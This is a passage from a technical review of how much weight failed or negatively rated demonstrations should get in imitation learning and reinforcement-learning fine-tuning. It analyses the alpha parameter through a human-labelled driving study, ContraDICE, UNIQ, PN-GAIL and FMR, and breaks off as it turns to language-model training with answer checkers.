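Alpha only multiplies R by a constant and subtracts another constant, so on average it changes the size of the training steps and not their direction. This assumes the samples are truly on-policy and alpha is the same for every problem. Zhu and colleagues still find large differences between training only on correct answers and training only on wrong ones. Those differences probably come from things the average leaves out, such as sampling just eight answers per problem and making several updates on each batch. With so few samples, reinforcing one correct answer can lower the probability of other correct answers that the model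 didn't sample.

### Baselines as a form of alpha

The table's first baseline comes from *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025), which subtracts an adjustable number V from each reward. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a V of 0.25 changes those rewards to 0.75 and −0.25. Raising V shifts weight from successes to failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same pair of weights, with V written as the average reward plus an offset.

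If V equals the average reward in the data, alpha is P/N. For example, with 20% correct answers, P/N is 20/80 and V/(1 − V) is 0.2/0.8, so both are 0.25. A lower V gives an alpha below P/N. Arnal and colleagues prove that their off-policy method improves the policy when V is no higher than the expected reward. Their argument differs from the one for squared error, but the boundary is the same if the expected reward is that of the recorded data.

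In GRPO, V is the group's average reward, so alpha varies between problems and changes as the model improves. Alpha is 0.25 when 20% of the answers are correct and 4 when 80% are. GRPO's rescaling affects both weights equally, so it doesn't change alpha. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a further 1 from the value of every wrong answer, which raises alpha from 1 to at least 2 when half the answers are correct.

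Reducing alpha can also be understood as lowering the baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is the same as leaving it alone and adding a term that imitates all the sampled answers, right or wrong. Le Roux and colleagues describe this as a pull towards the policy that produced the data. A smaller alpha therefore keeps the policy closer to past behaviour, including its mistakes. Cao and colleagues argue that this is useful when the recordings cover only some of the possible answers, because it stops the policy from moving towards answers for which the data provide no evidence.

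The number of examples matters as much as the factor. Alpha and N appear in these formulas only as a product, so doubling alpha has the same effect as recording every mistake twice. Le Roux and colleagues calculate an effective share of positive examples, which in terms of alpha is

P / (P + alpha·N)

At alpha = P/N, this share is exactly half. The share is a better number to compare between datasets than alpha. Their best results came at a share well below half, but with a method that gradually removes the push from answers that have become unlikely.

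### Alpha and the learning rate

Beck and colleagues found alpha hard to tune separately from the learning rate. The squared-error example shows why. If the output starts at the average good action, m₊, the good examples exert no pull on average, and the first training step moves the output by

2η·alpha·N·(m₊ − m₋)

This first step depends only on the product of alpha and the learning rate η, so doubling alpha while halving η leaves it unchanged. In a short training run, the effects of alpha and η remain hard to tell apart. The next table uses the state with three good examples at 0 and four bad ones at 0.2, a learning rate of 0.05, and no limit on the steering.

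| Alpha | Best output | Output after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.26 |
| 0.7 | −2.8 | −0.51 |
| 1 | none | −1.3 |

With alpha = 1 and a learning rate of 0.0143, the output after ten steps is also −0.26. From these outputs alone, an engineer couldn't tell a stable setting from one heading for full lock. A large alpha may therefore look successful in a short training run but fail in a longer one.

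Alpha also changes how quickly the output settles. Each step closes a fraction 2η·(P − alpha·N) of the remaining distance to the best output. In the example, P − alpha·N is 3 at alpha = 0 and 0.2 at alpha = 0.7, so learning is fifteen times slower. A learning rate fifteen times larger would compensate in that state, but in a state with the same three good examples and no bad ones, each step would overshoot and leave an error 3.5 times as large as before.

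The converted alphas leave out a similar difference in scale. Weights of 0.1 on good examples and 1 on bad ones have the same ratio as weights of 1 and 10, but the second pair makes every step of plain gradient descent ten times larger. Copying an alpha from another paper therefore also requires adjusting the learning rate.

The engineer can't choose alpha by the lowest loss on held-back recordings either, because alpha is part of the loss. Above the threshold, the loss can keep falling while the steering gets worse. She could compare all the settings on the same measure, such as the average error on good examples alone, but this would favour settings that ignore the mistakes. To find out whether the mistakes helped, she has to let each policy drive and measure how well it stays on the road.

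## What did the driving experiment behind alpha show?

In the study that introduced alpha, Beck and colleagues trained networks on one hour of recorded driving, then put each one in control of a simulated car and timed how long it stayed on the road. Networks trained with negative examples stayed on the road longer than networks trained without them. But the team tried only two values of alpha, 0 and 1, with their main loss.

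### An hour of driving

A person drove the car in a simulator built with the Unity game engine. For 20 minutes the driver drove as well as they could, and the team gave every frame a feedback of 1. For another 20 minutes the driver swerved in a wave, half the time on the right side of the road and half on the left. The last 20 minutes were "lane changing", in which the driver moved to one side, straightened out, stayed there and then came back. Swerving mostly shows the car at an angle to the road, while lane changing also shows it in the wrong place but pointing in the right direction.

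Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so the team kept only two or three per second. They also added a mirror image of each frame, with the steering angle reversed and the feedback unchanged. This gave 17,918 images for training and 3,162 for validation.

That is a small dataset for learning to steer from images, so the team started from Inception v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They kept roughly its first half and added new layers that output a steering angle. Training made five passes through the data in batches of 100, which is only about 900 steps.

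### From corrections to feedback

The team first thought of having a labeller score the driving with a slider from −1 to 1. They rejected this because the score would have to jump whenever a driver who was heading off the road began to turn back. They chose Backseat Driver instead, in which the labeller corrects the steering with a wheel. Dividing each correction by the largest one in the data gives a number c between −1 and 1. If the driver's angle is a, the feedback is

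f = 1 − |c| if c and a have the same sign, or if |c| is below a small tolerance

f = −|c| otherwise

Beck and colleagues set the tolerance to allow about five degrees. The idea behind the formula is that turning too gently in the correct direction is better than turning in the wrong direction.

Suppose the car is drifting towards the right verge while the driver steers slightly right, at 0.2. The labeller turns the wheel left, and c is −0.4. The driver's steering and c have different signs, so the feedback is −0.4. If the driver had already been steering left at −0.2 and the labeller had asked for the same further left turn, the feedback would have been 0.6.

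The labeller's correction also shows roughly what the correct angle is. If the largest correction was a full turn of 1, corrections and angles have the same units, and the correct angle in the first case is about 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2. The training loss uses only the −0.4, so it pushes an output of 0.3 further right, away from 0.2, although the labeller asked for left. An engineer could usually recover the direction, because negative feedback implies that the correction opposed the driver's steering, but the loss doesn't use this.

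The formula also treats equal errors differently. Suppose the right steering angle on a bend is 0.3, and the driver steers too little in one recorded frame and too much in a similar one.

| Driver's angle | Correction | Feedback | Corrected angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

For these two frames, training on the corrected angles gives an output of 0.3. Training on the feedback instead gives a best output of 0.1 at alpha = 0 and −0.03 at alpha = 1, so using the mistake makes the car steer slightly the wrong way. In practice, examples of good driving on the same bend, which have a feedback of 1, would reduce this error, but the example shows how much information can be lost by converting corrected angles to feedback.

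The formula also brings back the jumps the team wanted to avoid. When the driver is going nearly straight along the side of the road and the labeller asks for 0.3 to the left, the formula gives 0.7 for an angle of −0.01 and −0.3 for an angle of 0.01, although these angles are one degree apart.

An engineer can keep the direction even when the labeller is imperfect. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) propose MIND MELD, a method that learns to map people's flawed and differing feedback to better labels.

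Reaction delay also adds some noise. The delay that MacGlashan and colleagues cite is up to about two frames at this sampling rate, and Beck and colleagues don't describe correcting for it. It matters most when a swerving driver turns back, because the feedback changes sign at that point.

Beck and colleagues collected all the labels before training, so the feedback also reflects how good an action is for someone who drives well afterwards. They accept that an action that is good in this sense could be dangerous for a weaker driver. They consider this a minor problem in their data, because steering back to the middle of the road is good for almost anyone.

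### Three ways to use the feedback

The team compared three methods. The first is the scalar loss, f·(a − μ)², whose push away from a bad action grows without limit as the distance increases.

The second, which they call the exponential loss, moves the feedback into the exponent:

|a − μ|^(2f)

For a good example with f = 1, the loss is the ordinary squared error. For a bad example with f = −1, the loss is one divided by the squared distance, so it is infinite at the bad action and falls towards zero further away. The bad example therefore pushes the output less as the distance grows, and good examples in the same state can always stop the push eventually. The table shows the strength of this push for f = −1, measured by the slope of the loss.

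| Distance from the bad action | Scalar loss, alpha = 1 | Exponential loss, alpha = 1 | Exponential loss, alpha = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The drawback of a push that fades with distance is that it is enormous close to the bad action. This is probably why the team could not get the exponential loss to converge at alpha = 1 and had to use 0.1. In the earlier state with three good examples at 0 and four bad ones at 0.2, the scalar loss has no best output at alpha = 1. The exponential loss's best output is −0.93, which is almost full lock. Lowering alpha to 0.1 brings it back to −0.30.

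The exponential loss can also give weak feedback more weight than strong feedback. When the output is 0.1 away from a good example, the pull towards it is about 0.2 if the feedback f is 1 and about 1.3 if f is 0.1, so the weaker feedback produces a pull six times as strong. Beck and colleagues noticed that this breaks the rule that stronger feedback should count for more. In an appendix, they suggest keeping only the sign of f in the exponent and multiplying the loss by the size of f. They didn't test this change, which would fix the weighting but leave the push infinite at the bad action itself.

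The third method is FNet, the network that predicts feedback. The car takes the angle with the best predicted feedback from a list, so nothing pushes it away from bad actions. But the network has to learn how feedback depends on the angle, and Beck and colleagues report that it seemed to predict feedback mainly from the image. In bad positions the feedback was nearly always bad, except for the split second when the driver turned back.

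The good driving probably made this worse. All 20 minutes of it had a feedback of 1, so a network could predict those labels perfectly by recognising the middle of the lane and ignoring the steering angle. If FNet gives every angle nearly the same score, small prediction errors determine which one the car takes.

### How long the cars lasted

Each test drive ended when the car crashed or had all four tyres off the road. In the first comparison, three networks drove eight times each. The one trained with the scalar loss did best, but its drives lasted only about six seconds on average, so even the best of the three could hardly drive.

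The team then tuned only the scalar loss. At the default learning rate of 0.000001, replacing every feedback value with its sign (thresholding) raised the average from about 6 seconds to about 30. Keeping the original feedback and raising the learning rate to 0.000005 or 0.00001 did as well or better. Beck and colleagues conclude that thresholding helped mostly by making the training steps larger, and that graded feedback is useful once the learning rate is high enough.

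Changing the training settings therefore increased driving time with the scalar loss at least fivefold. The paper reports no such tuning for the exponential loss or FNet, so their poor results are weak evidence against them. FNet's tendency to ignore the angle is a more specific reason to doubt it, but longer or better-tuned training might have reduced this tendency.

To test the negative examples, the team trained networks with the scalar loss at alpha = 0 and alpha = 1, using the same three learning rates for both. The networks with alpha = 1 lasted much longer than their counterparts with alpha = 0. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the use of the bad frames differs. It also controls for the good recoveries, since the networks with alpha = 0 still learned from every frame where the driver was steering back correctly.

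For the final comparison, the team used a learning rate of 0.00001, which had worked best for both the scalar loss and behavioural cloning. They trained two more networks of each kind, making three of each, and gave every network eight drives. The networks trained with negative examples lasted more than 1.5 times as long on average and varied less. Neither kind drove for long, though; Beck and colleagues plot these averages on an axis marked up to 100 seconds.

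### Does this support alpha?

The results are weak evidence that negative examples can help a network stay on the road, because the 24 drives for each kind of training came from only three networks. If negative examples made no difference, all three networks trained with them would still outlast all three of the others one time in 20. One network of each kind also appears to have been the best performer in the tuning stage, which would tend to inflate both averages.

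Some of the 1.5-fold gain in the final comparison could come from how the good examples were weighted. According to the appendix, the behavioural cloning networks used thresholded feedback, so all their good examples counted equally, whereas the scalar loss gave clumsy recoveries less weight than good ones. The earlier comparison at matching learning rates avoids this problem, but it seems to have used one trained network per setting.

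Staying on the road is also an easier test than the team's stated aim of driving as close to the centre of the lane as possible. A car that weaves from side to side could stay on the road for a long time. All the driving took place in the simulator where the team had collected the data, and the paper is labelled "Work in Progress". Its conclusion that the experiment shows the hypothesis "to be true" is stronger than this evidence supports.

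There is even less evidence for an intermediate alpha. The scalar loss worked at alpha = 1, and Beck and colleagues never tried it at 0.25 or 0.5. They say they only wanted to show that negative examples can be beneficial at some weight. The nearest evidence for a smaller value is the exponential loss, which converged at 0.1. But alpha is in the exponent of that loss, so it changes the loss's shape. An alpha of 0.1 weakened the push by a factor of about 630 at a distance of 0.1 and about 3 at a distance of 2, so the result is little evidence of how a plain weight of 0.1 would work on squared error.

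Alpha = 1 probably didn't give bad examples full weight in practice, either. For a correction of 0.3, the feedback formula gives 0.7 to a driver turning the right way and −0.3 to one turning the wrong way, while all the deliberate good driving gets 1. Unless most corrections were more than half as large as the largest one, the average bad frame had less weight than the average good frame before alpha was applied. Thresholding removes this difference, so it increased the relative weight of bad examples as well as the size of the training steps. The paper doesn't report the total good and bad feedback, so readers can't calculate from it how close the networks were to the P/N threshold.

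Training lasted only about 900 steps, so a setting that would eventually drive the steering to full lock could still have looked good. Beck and colleagues saw a possible sign of this at the higher learning rates, where the loss on the validation images kept falling while the average error on the good ones began to rise. They hoped the network was finding better angles than the recorded ones, and its longer drives are consistent with that. But if the push from the bad examples had begun to grow out of control, it would produce the same pattern. Longer training would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

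The study also leaves out some milder ways of using the bad frames. One is to train on the driver's angle plus the labeller's correction, which would have needed no new labels. Another is to copy doubtful actions less strongly. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a driving study from the previous month, tried this when it added artificial disturbances to its recordings. To avoid imitating bad behaviour, it lowered the weight on the imitation loss in one model and randomly dropped that loss with a probability of 0.5 in another. Neither model reverses the imitation loss, so they don't test Beck and colleagues' idea.

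### The first author's second attempt

The closest thing to a replication is a master's thesis from the same group, *Human-Actor Human-Critic* (Beck, 2020). Beck first tested several methods on an artificial problem with a known answer, then returned to driving with steering corrections. In the artificial problem, the right action in state s was cos(s), the recorded actions were random, and a simulated labeller supplied corrections that were perfect, noisy or biased. Most methods had one version that used the whole correction and another that used only its size.

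FNet did about as well as the comparable methods that used only the size, and worse than every method that also used the direction. This is more direct evidence of how much discarding the direction hurts performance, although the problem had only one input and at most 150 examples.

The best methods used a margin. If the recorded angle is 0.2 and the labeller asks for a change of size 0.4 without giving a direction, the right angle is near −0.2 or 0.6. The margin method then penalises only outputs whose distance from 0.2 is much smaller or much larger than 0.4, so a bad action stops pushing the output away at about the right distance. None of the thesis's methods uses alpha, and none multiplies squared error by a negative number, which Beck now expects to diverge.

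Beck calls the results on 60 minutes of simulated driving, collected in the same way as before, "inconclusive". This time the networks were tested on recordings instead of being allowed to drive, and the recordings didn't include the correct angle for each image. Beck tried scoring the networks on frames where the labeller had asked for almost no correction, but most of those frames showed ordinary good driving, so they revealed little about recovery. A method that gave more weight to examples with small corrections did best on those frames and worse on the full set.

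FNet was far worse than every other method on both measures, which agrees with the earlier study. Beck suggests that the feedback may be too noisy, or that an hour of it is too little to learn from. It's unclear whether anyone outside the group has repeated the original driving test. The thesis proposes going back to the simulator, where a network has to deal with the results of its own steering.

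## What have later control studies found about bad demonstrations?

In Beck and colleagues' driving study, each marked frame pushed the policy away from one steering angle in one image. Later studies mostly compare whole patterns of behaviour, and they cover many more tasks.

### From actions to visits

A visitation distribution describes how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. For a policy π it is

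d(s, a) = (1 − γ)·π(a | s)·[P(s₀ = s) + γ·P(s₁ = s) + γ²·P(s₂ = s) + …]

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later visits count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the whole distribution add up to 1.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can leave a room by two doors, and the left one leads to the top of a staircase. The bad recordings show robots falling down the stairs, but those robots all came from the hallway, so no bad recording includes the choice of the left door. A loss on single actions therefore does not penalize that choice. A learner that compares how often states are visited can still avoid the left door, because going through it brings the robot to the top of the stairs more often. The learner needs some data on where each door leads, but nobody has to label the choice of door as a mistake.

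*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early method of this kind. The agent maximises a reward while keeping the states it visits as different as possible from those of a bad demonstrator. It learns which actions are good from the reward, because the demonstrator shows only what to avoid. Imitation learning has no reward, so the information about good actions has to come from somewhere else.

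### Close to the expert, far from the failures

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, get it from an expert. Their method, ContraDICE, looks for the visitation distribution d that minimises

KL(d ‖ d_G) − w·KL(d ‖ d_B)

where d_G is the expert's distribution and d_B is that of the bad demonstrations. Hoang and colleagues call the weight alpha, but it applies to each distribution as a whole and not to each example, so a separate letter avoids confusion. Both distributions add up to 1 however many recordings there are, which makes w equal to alpha divided by P/N. With one good demonstration and ten bad ones of the same length, a w of 0.6 corresponds to an alpha of 0.06.

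The objective is provably convex when w is at most 1, so it has no false minimum for training to get stuck in. Both divergences contain the same curved term, the sum of d·log d, and their other terms are linear in d. Subtracting w times the second divergence from the first leaves 1 − w times the curved term, so the objective curves upwards when w is below 1 and downwards when w is above 1. This works only for the KL divergence, because the curved terms in other measures of distance depend on d_G and d_B and don't cancel in the same way.

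In a problem with only one state, the best distribution has a simple form:

d(a) ∝ d_G(a)·[d_G(a) / d_B(a)]^(w/(1 − w))

The learner starts from the expert's frequencies and raises the frequency of each action that the expert takes more often than the bad demonstrators do. Suppose the expert takes three actions with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bad demonstrators take them with frequencies 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

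| w | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second action also disappears because its ratio is lower than the first action's, even though the expert takes it more often than the bad demonstrators do. Above 1, always taking any one of the three actions is a local minimum, so training could settle on the third, which is the worst.

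This limit is the alpha threshold in another form. If the good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width centred on m₊ and m₋, the best distribution is a bell curve centred on

m₊ + [w/(1 − w)]·(m₊ − m₋)

which is the same shift as under squared error. A w of 0.6 would therefore move the steering 1.5 times the gap between the good and bad angles, in the direction away from the bad one. Convexity guarantees that there is a best answer, but not that the car should steer that way.

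ContraDICE prevents most of this overshoot through the way it produces its final policy. It first trains two classifiers on a pool of expert and unlabelled recordings. One estimates how much more common a piece of behaviour is in the expert data than in the pool, and the other does the same for the bad data. The score of a recorded step is the logarithm of the first ratio minus w times the logarithm of the second. In the detailed algorithm, both classifiers take as input the state that an action led to, not the action itself. The method then learns a value Q for each action, which reflects the scores of that step and later ones, and finally clones the actions in the pool with a weight of exp(Q/β), where β is a constant.

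That weight is always positive, and a bad action gets a small one. The final step therefore never pushes the policy away from any action, and little in it would lead the policy to output an angle that nobody recorded.

The ratio also helps the learner identify which actions in a failed recording were at fault. In the earlier example of a robot arm fetching a cup, the successful and failed recordings share their first 60 actions, so the ratio of good to bad is the same for all 60 and doesn't push the learner towards other actions. The ratio helps less with the driver who swerves and recovers. If someone marks that whole recording as bad and the expert never goes near the edge of the road, the turn back appears only in the bad data, and the learner will treat it as bad.

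### How much the bad data added

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks. Four tasks require a simulated body to run or hop, four require a robot hand to do things like swing a hammer or open a door, and one takes place in a kitchen. Each dataset had one expert demonstration, 10 or 25 bad ones, and a large unlabelled pool. The bad demonstrations came from a weaker source, such as a policy acting at random, and the pool contained everything from that source plus more expert demonstrations (30 for running and hopping, 100 for the hand, and one for the kitchen). A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

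| Method | Learns from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | expert | 2.9 |
| Behavioural cloning | unlabelled | 26.4 |
| ILID | expert, unlabelled | 32.4 |
| ReCOIL | expert, unlabelled | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with w = 0 | expert, unlabelled | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | bad, unlabelled | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | expert, bad, unlabelled | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | expert, bad, unlabelled | 94.1 |

The two versions of ContraDICE differ only in whether they use the bad data, and using it added about 15 points. ContraDICE beat ReCOIL, the best earlier method, by 37 points, but most of that lead came from other parts of the algorithm. ContraDICE scored highest on 17 of the 18 datasets, and ReCOIL was slightly ahead on the other, a kitchen dataset.

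DWBC-GB, the only comparison method that used all three kinds of data, did worse than cloning the unlabelled pool. Hoang and colleagues built it by adapting an older method, and they take its poor result as a sign that using bad data naively can do harm. That seems right, but one adaptation is a weak test of what other methods could do with the same data.

### No expert at all

*No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) presents a method that learns only from bad demonstrations and unlabelled data. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier methods on standard benchmarks. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024), a preprint on the same problem, describes a method that searches for a reward and a policy together. The reward should be low on the bad demonstrations and high on what the policy does, so the policy's visits shift away from those in the bad demonstrations.

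The last step in UNIQ is again weighted cloning, in which the policy copies the unlabelled recordings but gives less weight to whatever resembles the bad demonstrations. The policy therefore learns good behaviour if the recordings contain it, and otherwise copies the least bad behaviour available.

Hoang and colleagues argue that, in theory, the result of training doesn't depend on the quality of the pool of unlabelled data. This may hold for the reward, which the method corrects for the pool's make-up, but the last step can only copy behaviour that is in the pool. In one task, the final policy's cost ranged from 12.2 to 55.5 across three pools with different shares of safe behaviour.

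The main tests used simulated robots that collect a return for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. A trajectory counted as unsafe if its total cost exceeded a limit. The table shows results for a pool of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories.

| Task | Cloning the pool: return / cost | SafeDICE: return / cost | UNIQ: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
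| Car, goals | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car, buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same setting, combines the bad data, negatively weighted, with the pool and imitates the result. It hardly improved on plain cloning here. UNIQ cut the cost in every task. It kept more than 80% of the return in the goal tasks but lost most of it in the button tasks. For the car, the return fell by 76% and the cost by 66%, so the cost per point of return rose from 9.1 to 12.9.

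Hoang and colleagues explain that unsafe behaviour earns more in these tasks, so a policy that avoids it cannot earn a high return. That is plausible, but a robot that barely moves would also have a low cost and a low return. In another test, which varied the number of bad demonstrations, UNIQ had a lower cost than a policy cloned from only the safe demonstrations. This suggests that UNIQ avoids unsafe behaviour more than the safe demonstrators did, which may not be what the engineer wants.

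Researchers are still proposing new methods for this problem. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) also infer what is safe from trajectories marked as non-preferred.

### Evidence from people

A much simpler method, *Ergodic imitation*, had already learned a task from bad demonstrations alone. It represents a task by how much time a demonstration spends in each region of the state space. It adds up the distributions from good demonstrations, subtracts those from bad ones, and has a controller spend time in each region in the proportions that remain. The controller needs a model of how the system moves but doesn't need to copy any recorded action.

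The task was to swing up a pole hinged to a simulated cart and balance it. The researchers had three failed demonstrations and no successful ones to subtract them from, so they added a uniform distribution, which gives every state the same weight. Subtracting the failures left the states they had missed, including the upright one. The controller got the pole upright after about 20 seconds of a 30-second run. This worked because the relevant states had only two dimensions, the pole's angle and its speed, and failed attempts cover much of such a small space. The researchers accept that learning from failures alone is probably impractical for most tasks.

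They also combined three successes and three failures from each of the 24 novice participants. The novices' failures were unsuccessful attempts from the worst of their three practice sessions, although the study also includes some deliberately bad demonstrations by one of the researchers. The controllers that learned from this mixture balanced the pole for significantly longer than controllers that learned from successes alone, and for longer than the participants themselves.

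Part of that gain may come from having more data. According to the abstract, the comparison used equal amounts of data, but in the example the paper illustrates, the successes-only controller learned from three recordings and the combined one from six. A second test with a simulated robot arm avoids this problem by comparing five good demonstrations with a mixture of three good and two bad. The arm had to wipe a table without touching an object on it. Over ten runs for each set of demonstrations, the arm sometimes hit the object after learning from only good ones. With the mixture it never failed, and its median success was 100%. With the two bad demonstrations alone, it rarely hit the object but left much of the table unwiped, the same pattern as UNIQ's in the button tasks.

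### Recordings that are partly good

Many demonstrations fall between expert and useless, and two other methods judge them in smaller pieces. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy earns a reward for behaviour the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. Unlike ContraDICE and UNIQ, GAIL requires the policy to practise the task during training.

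An earlier method, 2IWIL, gives each demonstrated action a confidence score r, the probability that it is optimal, and weights it by that score. A common bad action can still outweigh a rare good one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a bad action with a score of 0.2 appears five times as often as a good one with a score of 0.8, so its total weight is 5 × 0.2, or 1, compared with 0.8 for the good action. PN-GAIL treats each demonstration both as an example to copy, with weight r, and as an example to avoid, with weight 1 − r.

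If those are the only two actions, solving the three objectives for this example gives a policy that takes the poor one 83% of the time under GAIL, 56% under 2IWIL and 28% under PN-GAIL. The negative half therefore cuts the error to half that of 2IWIL. PN-GAIL has no separate alpha to tune, because the confidence score sets the balance, but somebody has to supply some of those scores.

2IWIL uses a classifier to predict the missing scores, and Liu and colleagues found a familiar fault in the classifier's loss. The loss gives a labelled example a coefficient of 1 − r − u for being classified as non-optimal, where r is the example's score and u is the share of examples without a score. If 80% have no score, the coefficient is negative for every r above 0.2, and training can lower the loss without limit by pushing the classifier's output for that example further towards "optimal". To counter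 this, they add terms that cancel on average. They report that their method, PN-GAIL, outperformed the baseline methods on six control tasks.

Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, use feedback of −1, 0 or 1 on single steps. Their method, FMR, adds a term to the loss of any imitation algorithm. When an action b gets negative feedback, the term is

log(10)·π(b | s)

or about 2.3 times the probability of that action. Unlike the reversed loss, this term can't go below zero. With a softmax policy, it lowers the bad action's score by an amount proportional to π_b(1 − π_b), which fades as the action becomes rare. That is the same pattern as when the policy samples its own fresh mistakes, although the data here are fixed recordings.

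The term opposes the imitation loss but does not replace it. If a state has only one example, with negative feedback, ordinary cloning still pushes the policy toward the bad action, and the two effects balance when the policy takes that action 43% of the time. FMR therefore probably works best with an algorithm that already gives doubtful data less weight. In the tests, it did best with ReCOIL, which is designed for mixed data.

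Poole and Lee adapted simulated safety tasks in which the environment penalizes rule-breaking, and measured misalignment as the share of steps penalized. In two navigation tasks, the agent had to reach a goal by a particular route, and invisible hazards detected departures from it. In three others, a simulated body had to move without exceeding a speed limit. The learner got 10, 25 or 50 good demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones. The table shows the largest reductions in misalignment reported for each task.

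| Task | Source of the feedback | Reduction in misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Route through the middle | a person | up to 92% |
| Route along the edges | a person | up to 67% |
| Slow swimming | the simulator | up to 98% |
| Slow hopping | the simulator | about 75% |
| Slow walking | the simulator | up to 76% |

The headline figure of 98% comes from a task in which the simulator generated negative feedback from the same rule violations it later used to score the policy. This result shows that the method can use accurate feedback, but the navigation results are better evidence of what it can do with human feedback. Success rates in navigation also rose, so the agents weren't avoiding hazards by standing still.

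Most of the benefit came from negative feedback. Removing the positive feedback hardly changed the navigation results, and the speed-limited tasks mostly used none. The exception was walking, where positive feedback on the good demonstrations helped. Walking has 729 possible actions, which fits the earlier point that a bad example rules out a smaller share of a larger set.

### When bad demonstrations add most

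Bad data seem to help most when good data are scarce. On nine of ContraDICE's datasets, the version without bad demonstrations already scored above 90, and adding them raised the score by at most 12 points. On five others, adding them raised the score by 28 to 58 points, and these five account for about two thirds of the total improvement. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, was on a task where the hand has to move an object. Part of this pattern arises because a low score leaves more room to improve.

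ContraDICE reached its best performance with three to five expert demonstrations and no bad ones, or with one expert demonstration and ten bad ones. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad demonstrations are worth about one good one. Complementary labels were worth far less in the example with ten options, where it took 13.5 of them to match one ordinary label. The bad demonstrations were probably worth more because the pool already contained the right behaviour, and they only had to help the learner recognise which recordings not to copy. An engineer without such a pool shouldn't expect the same rate.

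Poole and Lee reach a similar conclusion about imperfect demonstrations. Most of their demonstrations crossed the middle of the map, so they contained usable pieces of the middle route but very little of the edge route, and FMR helped less on the edge route. Telling the learner that irrelevant behaviour is bad teaches it little. They suspect that negative feedback is most useful where a demonstration departs from the right path.

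The amount of feedback also matters. When Poole and Lee removed feedback from half of the imperfect navigation demonstrations, performance fell slightly. With feedback on only a fifth of them, FMR was barely better than ReCOIL without feedback. They chose which demonstrations kept feedback at random, and might have lost less performance by keeping it on the most instructive mistakes.

### How sensitive the results are to the weight

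Hoang and colleagues tested how strongly ContraDICE should avoid the bad behaviour by varying the weight on avoiding it, w, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They report that w had a noticeable effect but that the method was robust over a broad range of values. Their final settings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and they used 0.4 or 0.6 for 14 of the 18 datasets.

Values of w close to 1 are risky, even though the objective is still convex, because a few steps could dominate training. The training formula divides a step's score by 1 − w and then takes the exponential. For a score of 2, the result is about 150 when w is 0.6 and about 485 million when w is 0.9.

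They also tried w at 1 and above, using a modified formula without the division, and the results were poor overall. Because they changed the formula and the weight together, these results don't show that avoiding failures should never count for more than copying successes.

The constant β, which controls how sharply the final cloning step favours high-value actions, may need more careful tuning than w. Hoang and colleagues say β needs little tuning, but on one hopping dataset the score was 7.9 with β at 10, 67.4 at 20 and 94.4 at 30. A poor choice there could easily hide any benefit from the bad demonstrations.

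Poole and Lee also searched over FMR's settings and used the same ones for four of their five tasks. For walking, performance improved when they doubled the weight on FMR's added term and gave positive feedback on the good demonstrations. UNIQ has no expert term, so it has no balance to set. The ergodic imitation study scaled each demonstration by its length and did not test other weights.

These constants are much easier to choose in a simulator, where a failed trial does no damage, and the reported results for ContraDICE, UNIQ, FMR and ergodic imitation all come from simulators. People supplied the pole-balancing attempts and the navigation demonstrations and feedback, but none of these policies controlled a physical machine. The labels were also unusually clean. In UNIQ's tests, trajectories were labeled bad based on a cost the simulator computed, and in ContraDICE's, based on the dataset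 they came from. Hoang and colleagues leave noisy labels to future work, but an engineer working with a real car would have to deal with them from the start.

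## How much weight should failures get in training a language model?

In mathematics and programming, a checking program can mark a language model's answers right or wrong. This makes it easy to test how the weight given to failures affects training, and several groups have done so.

Arnal and colleagues recommend giving failures slightly less weight than usual, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who give each failure ten times the weight of a success. Arnal's team trained on stored answers and Zhu's on fresh ones, but this explains only part of the disagreement.

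The studies are easier to compare if we look at alpha relative to P/N, which here is the number of right answers to a problem divided by the number of wrong ones. If six of eight answers are right, P/N is 3, so even an alpha of 2 leaves most of the weight on the successes.

### Stored answers

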